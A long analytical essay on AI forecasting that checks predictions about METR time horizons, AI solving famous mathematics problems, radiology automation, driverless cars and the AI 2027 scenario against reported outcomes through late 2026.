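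Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for a slowdown. They treat a system's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each factor follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. On this view, reasoning arrived as growth in basic ability began to slow and hid that slowdown, and progress will level off unless another breakthrough follows. They write that whether to expect one "can only be answered by domain knowledge".

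They also prove that multiplying several S-curves can produce a long stretch of exponential growth followed by a plateau. In the simplified version used for the proof, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each component contributes less as it matures. But the measured growth rate rose in 2024. Their fitted model accounts for the rise by adding a reasoning boost when the first reasoning models appear, so a similar addition in future could raise the rate again.

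METR's more general reason for not fitting S-curves is that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. When a quantity has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, an S-curve is only about 1 percent below the corresponding exponential. Measurements that may be off by a factor of two cannot show a difference that small, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

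Scott Alexander replied to the paper in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential must level off eventually, but points out that forecasters often expect this too soon. UN forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters kept predicting that solar power's growth would stall. He puts the plateau paper at the top of his list of such forecasts because the next model released was far above the paper's curve.

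For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, the median expectation is another seven years. The chance of it ending within two is

$$1 - \frac{7}{7+2} \approx 0.22$$

But Alexander also says to count from the last change in the trend. That supports using seven years to forecast whether AI will keep improving, but not whether it will keep improving at the current pace. If that pace began in late 2024, it was about two years old in late 2026, and the same formula gives a 50 percent chance of another change within the next two years. The formula doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and a further acceleration.

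### Did the measuring stick change?

Part of the apparent acceleration could come from a change in the tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public record up to August 2026, compared seven models that METR measured on both its original and its enlarged task sets. One doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the enlarged set (95 percent interval: 1.02 to 1.39). A horizon that doubled every 109 days on the original tasks should therefore double about every 90 days on the enlarged set, almost exactly the rate METR found for models since 2024.

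The change of tasks therefore explains why the columns of METR's table differ, but not why the doubling time is shorter for models since 2024. On the original tasks alone, it was 109 days for those models, compared with 196 days for all models.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his audit came from METR's programme, so they do not independently confirm one another. Only seven of his 62 AI systems had both a published time horizon and an estimate of training computation, too few to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Epoch AI's index draws on dozens of other benchmarks and shows an even larger break, which helps to confirm the change but is less help in separating those two effects.

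Measuring progress by time horizon may also have exaggerated the change in 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI depends on how long they take people. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

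The leading models passed through this easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached nearly an hour the following February. The kind of scale error described earlier probably explains some of that elevenfold gain. But the horizon rose more than fivefold in the next nine months, well beyond the easy stretch, so scale error cannot explain the whole acceleration.

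The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He uses Epoch AI's index to estimate that leading models had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. OpenAI's data on work inside the company imply a horizon of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

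Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and reports that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a different growth rate, but they do suggest that a regime shift in checkable tasks may not carry over fully to messier ones, as one would expect if training on checkable answers caused the shift.

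### A second break, or the first one arriving late

By the end of 2025 Todd had accepted the faster trend, and his forecasts became more accurate. Within a year, forecasters faced the same problem again. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR also found that AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup.

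In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation for the finding. The 2024 break was in OpenAI's trend, which nearly matched the industry's because OpenAI then held the record for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

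As in the protein-folding contest, the rate at which a record improves can change because a different team now holds it. Epoch AI's index put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174 a year later. If the scale has stayed the same, that 20-point gain exceeds the 14 or 15 points that the previous trend would have added. Either explanation could account for the larger gain.

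If the cause is a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should rise once and then hold at the new rate until the method stops producing gains. If AI is doing much of the research, each better model could speed up work on its successor, and the pace might keep rising. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

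## Famous open problems in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved one of these Millennium Prize problems. AI systems solved two more within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, along with hundreds of less famous open problems. Almost nobody had published a forecast that this was likely before the 2030s, and the results of one large survey suggested the 2050s.

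### What forecasters expected

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. VentureBeat reported that researchers in the previous round, in 2023, had expected this in 27 years, or about 2050, and theorems good enough for a top journal in 22 years. The expected date for solving a famous problem therefore moved about four years later while the models were improving, though a survey median can easily shift that much by chance.

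LEAP, the expert panel that forecast FrontierMath scores, was less pessimistic. Its *Wave 2* (2025) survey, run from 18 August to 15 September 2025, asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least even odds and another quarter giving 10 percent or less.

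Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP research, gave 2 percent by 2027, 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

### One solution in twenty-five years

The simplest structural forecast ignores AI and counts solutions. One Millennium problem fell in the 25 years after the institute announced the list. If solutions arrive at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is

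$$P = 1 - e^{-t/25}$$

Over the 28 months (2.33 years) from the end of August 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that anybody solves any of the six remaining problems, with or without AI, comes to about 9 percent.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any solution, at one per 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| Median LEAP expert, AI solves or assists | 10% | 20% | 60% |
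| Todd, same question | 7% | | |
| Mayland, same question | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts' figures for 2027 and 2030 nearly match the base rate for a solution of any kind. They make sense only if AI would play a large part in nearly every solution or make solutions more frequent. Metaculus users were less sure that AI would be involved. In November 2025 they gave a 38 percent chance on isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Multiplying 9 percent by 38 percent gives only about a 3 percent chance that AI solves one before 2028, although solutions in which AI only assisted would raise that figure.

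A rate based on a single solution is very uncertain, and it depends on when counting starts. Mayland pointed out that the problems were not new in 2000 and put their average age at roughly 100 years. Seven problems of that age make 700 problem-years with one solution. At that rate, there is a 2 percent chance that at least one of the six open problems will be solved by the end of 2027.

But this longer count is biased because the institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000, which excluded comparable ones solved earlier. Davidson's figure for notable conjectures, a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any year, is a better check. For six open problems, it gives an 8 percent chance that at least one will be solved by the end of 2027, close to the first estimate.

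### Who used the base rate, and who trusted DeepMind

The panel's written explanations contain a second kind of evidence, a statement by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

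According to LEAP, panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement as strong, concrete evidence. Panelists with low forecasts usually did not mention it or dismissed it as company talk. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that only one of seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Those with high forecasts mostly did not discuss this base rate, or argued that AI had changed the situation. Each group had evidence that the other barely addressed, and few panelists seem to have asked how far one piece of evidence should move their estimate away from what the other suggested.

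Mayland started from the slow historical rate and then asked whether Hassabis was "a serious person" whose timetable deserved weight. He called that judgement the biggest factor in his forecast of 40 percent for 2030, about twice the panel's median. He was surprised that others had not adjusted their forecasts more, but noted that some might never have seen Hassabis's statement.

Specialists had been discussing the reported project since June on the Lean Zulip, a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean. But DeepMind did not post its new results on fluid equations until 18 September, three days after the panel closed.

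The two camps also disagreed about what solving the problems would require. Optimists noted that mathematics is easy to check, and expected larger versions of current models to be enough. Pessimists answered that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

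A rule of the prize complicates scoring these forecasts. The institute accepts a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable outlet, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In the one previous case, the award came seven years after publication. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, which is why Mayland's first figure is only 2 percent. If only solutions accepted by the institute count, his 2027 forecast will probably score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Todd calls his own 7 percent "woefully off", and it was far too low as a forecast of what AI could do, but it may be slightly too high as a forecast of what the institute will have accepted by 2027.

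### May to November 2026

The year's first famous result concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among $n$ points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows only slightly faster than $n$, eventually staying below $n^{1.01}$, or $n$ to any other power above 1. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. People contributed mainly by checking and explaining it.

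One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the AI proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". No earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. By this judgement, AI reached the level of a top journal about 19 years earlier than the 2023 survey implied.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample he found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point to a new point by polynomial formulas. It states that if a certain determinant built from a map's derivatives is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map reverses the first. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and that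 several mathematicians independently verified the result. The counterexample is simple to check by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version has four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026. According to the paper, a smooth outside force can set a resting fluid moving so that its speed grows without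 limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. They gave different groups of AI agents different versions of each problem. About 100 agents then solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

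Translating the argument into Lean so that a computer could check every step took another 17 hours. According to this account, people supplied no steps of the proof, but they chose the problem, divided up the search and decided where to concentrate it.

The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had used AI to solve a version of the viscosity-free problem with an outside force. They built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on breakdowns with an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The agents therefore had earlier human work to build on, but nobody outside the company can say how much that work contributed.

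By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had also proved, with heavy use of AI, that the fluid can break down without any outside force.

#### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites the company's own figures, which are that 63 percent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 234, or 6 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper puts very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents had used about 130 billion tokens.

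Human involvement was usually slight. Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* report that most of these results came from a single prompt. These results were checked less thoroughly than the year's other results. Forty-two percent had a full Lean proof, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems, and Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

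The October paper, which took much more computing than the rest, made partial progress on the most famous problem of all, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It holds that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly ½. The paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. As a result, the usual estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is wrong by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$, compared with about $x^{1/2}$ if the hypothesis holds. For $x = 10^{16}$, that is a possible error of $10^{14}$ instead of $10^{8}$.

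#### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The division of labour was very different from October's. Alpöge had guided the work for months and chosen the ideas to combine, and Claude then supplied much of the technical argument. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, because a written version ran to hundreds of thousands of pages.

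Nobody could read such a proof, so checking it meant checking the code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement for Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the whole proof. Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

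Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and is writing a guide for human readers (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The guide's 265-page second draft still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements, so explaining the proof will take much longer than verifying it did. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

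### Which signs came early

Hassabis's timetable ended in mid-July 2026, and OpenAI's agents finished less than two months later, on 5 September. A forecaster who had trusted him would have been nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. His statement was more useful as a sign that well-informed people thought current methods could solve the problem than as a promise by DeepMind.

The best-documented forecast from early 2026 came from Ajeya Cotra, who developed the biological anchors model. In mid-January she made ten predictions about the year, two in each of five areas. For mathematics, she gave an 80 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. Every model had failed the hardest problem in 2025. She gave a 20 percent chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference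 in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

Cotra scored her predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad. The second prediction was harder to judge, because AI had settled more than a dozen real open questions but still wrote too badly to produce the papers unaided. She decided that it had come true "in spirit". AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while its progress in organising events and making videos was roughly on track. Across all five areas, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

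Her 20 percent forecast was not much of a miss. It was also far more useful than the survey's, because it was about an intermediate result that could happen within months. Anyone who gave a 20 percent chance to a top-journal paper in 2026 could hardly be confident that a Millennium problem was thirty years from being solved.

Some mathematicians changed their minds during the year. Daniel Litt of Toronto bet in March 2025 that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and he had conceded the bet by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In May a contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* bet that progress would not level off soon, and expected AI to soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked.

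Other forecasts were slower to change. In June 2026, after the unit distance result, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was still December 2035. That question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, and only 17 people had answered it, so it is weak evidence of what well-informed forecasters thought. Still, the two requirements hardly explain a median more than nine years away.

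Two more signs came in August. Anthropic reported that Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People gave it no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. Even very long proofs could therefore now be checked. Anthropic also announced that Claude had greatly improved a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, as a by-product of an attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis.

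Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a fair description of the mathematics, since the partial result did not lead directly to a proof, but it was a misleading guide to timing. The same company's next models and one of the same mathematicians had a full proof about three months later.

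On 3 September, Tao (2026), in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, described how a company might use enormous computing power to solve Navier–Stokes privately while adding little to anyone's understanding. He meant this as a warning, not a forecast, and OpenAI's agents were already running. The signs were strong by then, but they gave only days or weeks of notice. Mayland's 40 percent by 2030 seems about as high a probability as a careful forecaster could have justified from the information available in September 2025.

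### A new regime or a steep curve?

The old rate of solutions no longer applies. At one solution per 25 years, the chance of two or more in a single year is about 1 in 1,300. But the number of solved problems can jump even if the models' ability improves gradually.

Steady improvement on the logit scale can look like a sudden jump in the number of problems solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 percent of some 4,000 open problems, or more than two hundred. Suppose all those problems were equally hard and models had been improving on them by 3.5 logits a year, the rate at which FrontierMath scores rose during 2025. The same effort would then have solved seven or eight of them a year earlier, and probably none two years earlier.

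This is only a rough guide to the real case, for two reasons. Open problems vary greatly in difficulty, so steady improvement should have produced more easy successes early on. Also, nobody gave 4,000 open problems to a model in 2024 or 2025, so some of the jump came from people starting to try. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Part of that rise came from better models, and part from many mathematicians starting to use them at about the same time.

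*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a survey from August 2026, found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were only partly resolved. Researchers rarely write papers about failed attempts, so the high success rate is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. The number of problems is more informative. A forecaster who had tracked such modest results would have seen the change months before the number of solved Millennium problems rose above one.

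There is also evidence that AI ability jumped. OpenAI called the internal model it began training in late August a "step change" and said that a new period of AI progress had begun. The company had an interest in saying so, and it used far more computing power on Navier–Stokes than anyone had previously used on a single problem. The October results are harder to attribute to computing power, since most took about three hours each. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results reflect a better model or a better choice of problems.

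 The rate of solutions changed abruptly, but the models' ability may only have kept rising along a curve that was already steep.

The pessimists on the panel were partly right about how AI works. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the zeta function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of breakdown without an outside force follows one of the routes specialists expected. The Riemann proof appears to draw on the full range of modern number theory, though nobody understands it well enough yet to say how new its ideas are. If AI mostly combined known techniques, the pessimists' mistake was to assume that this could not solve famous problems.

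Fame may be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports results on 49 open problems that Epoch AI had collected and graded by importance. AI, alone or with people, had solved 6 of the 22 least important, 2 of 18 in the next grade, 1 of 6 "major advances" and 1 of 3 "breakthroughs". These samples are tiny, but the success rate does not obviously fall as importance rises. Forecasters had little reason to expect AI to progress slowly from minor problems to famous ones.

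The same survey estimates that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90 percent of the time. That estimate is hard to reconcile with 10 solutions out of 49, or with roughly 234 out of 4,000. Most of the open problems given to AI are still unsolved. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an essay published in October, reported that several mathematicians expected AI companies to lose interest in mathematics soon. The essay described continued improvement as the more rational assumption, and the Riemann proof appeared the following month.

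## Forecasts of rapid change that came too early

In mathematics, Hassabis's optimism was a better guide than the slow rate at which people had solved Millennium problems. In radiology and driverless cars, people with equally good inside knowledge expected changes that did not happen by the dates they announced. The technology in both fields worked in demonstrations, and forecasters set dates for widespread use directly from those results.

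A capability forecast is about what a system can do under stated conditions, such as finding tumours in a set of scans, while a forecast of use is about how many people rely on the system, pay for it or lose their jobs to it.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the two eminent AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object. Neural networks had recently become very good at labelling images, including medical ones, and radiologists spend much of their time interpreting images.

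Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more radiologists, and hospitals want to hire more than they can find. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

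Hinton was much closer on capability. Knowable Magazine reports that about three quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that US regulators had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, and that some interpret images as well as trained radiologists or better. But these tools do particular tasks, which is less than Hinton predicted. He has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he also admits overestimating the speed of change.

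A program with a high score on a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in a hospital, because most diseases are rare. Suppose a program catches 95 percent of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. On a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one patient in 200 has the disease, 10,000 scans produce about 48 correct alarms and 498 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to human readers, but they can also use other things they know about the patient.

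People and programs also make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines a program that finds 95 percent of lung nodules while radiologists find 90 percent. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 0.5 percent, which is a reason to keep both. In practice they do worse, because people tend to defer to the program. In one study, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI gave a wrong answer.

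Even an AI that read images perfectly would not have eliminated the radiologist's job. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and nobody has settled who is liable when an AI misses a diagnosis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases operate. Their caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so they would have had to read each case in 20 percent less time to keep their hours the same. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist, says his company's AI tools save close to an hour per shift, which is only about 10 percent of a ten-hour shift.

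A base-rate forecast would have started from how slowly medical specialties grow or shrink. Specialist training takes five or six years, and careers last decades. If every hospital had taken Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped admitting radiology trainees, those already in training would have kept qualifying until about 2021. If perhaps 3 percent of radiologists had then retired each year, about 86 percent of the 2021 workforce would still have been working in 2026. Following the advice could therefore have worsened the shortage but could not have emptied the profession in ten years.

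The right reference class is less obvious for the longer run. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, compares radiologists with accountants, who moved into advisory work when spreadsheets took over their routine calculations. They could also be compared with telephone operators, whose jobs mostly disappeared after exchanges became automatic. Radiologists resemble accountants for now because AI does only part of their work, and Herpfer limits his reassurance to a world without AGI.

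Hinton based his forecast on evidence from machine learning, but most of the obstacles were visible only to people working in hospitals. Langlotz replied nearly a decade ago that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't, and his prediction has held up better than Hinton's.

### Driverless cars

Carmakers and engineers gave specific dates for driverless cars. In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless-car project, said that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it planned a commercial service in dense cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

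They had working prototypes. In October 2015 one of Google's cars drove a blind man, with nobody else on board, through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Urmson was therefore not far off about when the technology would first carry paying passengers, but far too early about when a teenager could do without a licence.

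Waymo's rivals did worse. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise launched in San Francisco in 2022 and pulled its cars off the streets the next year after its handling of an accident, as Fortune (2024) reports. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. In 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Tesla's robotaxis operated only in Austin and that only a few had no human safety monitor.

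Ordinary evidence about project delays would have improved General Motors' forecast. The students in the thesis study described earlier took about 1.6 times as long as they expected, and Kahneman's textbook team took about four times as long. General Motors allowed roughly two years for its launch. Multiplying that by the same factors gives a launch between 2021 and 2026, and Cruise's came in 2022. Two such different projects make a crude reference class, but the resulting range was more accurate than the company's plan.

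By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and giving more than half a million rides a week. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, counts 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's latest recall filings, less than half a percent of the million that Musk had expected Tesla alone to have six years earlier. Still, Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News reports that weekly rides rose tenfold, from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, which means they doubled about every six and a half months. Waymo has published no higher round figure since, and FutureSearch thinks the company is very unlikely to reach its target of a million weekly rides by the end of 2026.

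#### What a prototype does not meet

A prototype covers too few miles to encounter many rare situations. If a situation occurs once in a million miles, a car that drives a million test miles has a 37 percent chance of never encountering it. FutureSearch puts Waymo's driverless mileage in November 2026 at 6 million miles a week, so the fleet would encounter it about six times a week.

Freeway construction zones have been one such problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that another car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police slow all freeway traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and fixes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After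 A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, and that the halt in California was its second of the year. Waymo told Paoletto (2026) that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo reports that over 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. These figures imply one injury-causing crash per 1.5 million miles, compared with one per 260,000 for human drivers. A regulator can accept these figures and still object to cars that repeatedly drive toward construction workers. A forecaster who tracked only average safety would have expected regulators to grant permission earlier and keep it in place.

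More recent forecasts show the same disagreement about obstacles. Driverless cars provided about 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Experts on the LEAP panel expected 7.3 percent in 2027, while Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who took Hassabis seriously about mathematics, expected 2.2 percent. He started from a yearly doubling and allowed for factories, capital and city-by-city regulation. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

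Waymo was giving roughly 150,000 rides a week at the end of 2024. Mayland's doubling puts the share at about 1 percent at the end of 2026, or 550,000 rides a week if the whole market has stayed about the same size. His 2027 figure would require about 1.2 million rides a week, and the experts' figure about 4 million. Mayland's figure is much more likely, though another company's rapid expansion could still change that.

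### Was *AI 2027* too early?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to judge because its most dramatic events are still ahead. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Most of the team privately expected this to happen later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median forecast of 2028 and considered 2027 the most likely year.

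Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75 percent.

The change from 65 to 75 percent may not mean much, because the method of averaging matters just as much. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75. The grades for particular measures also varied widely:

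- On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, though its market value lagged.
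- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research scored only 17 percent, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

If the pace stayed at 65 percent, the events forecast for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. A delay of one or two years is small compared with the error in the driverless-car forecasts, but the calculation assumes that the same multiplier applies to every event, including those that depend on feedback.

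After postponing their dates, the forecasters brought some of them closer again in 2026. In February, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median in the August update was still January 2030, more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, although the two shared a model and most of their evidence.

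In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They defined such a researcher as AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if those humans were the best in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

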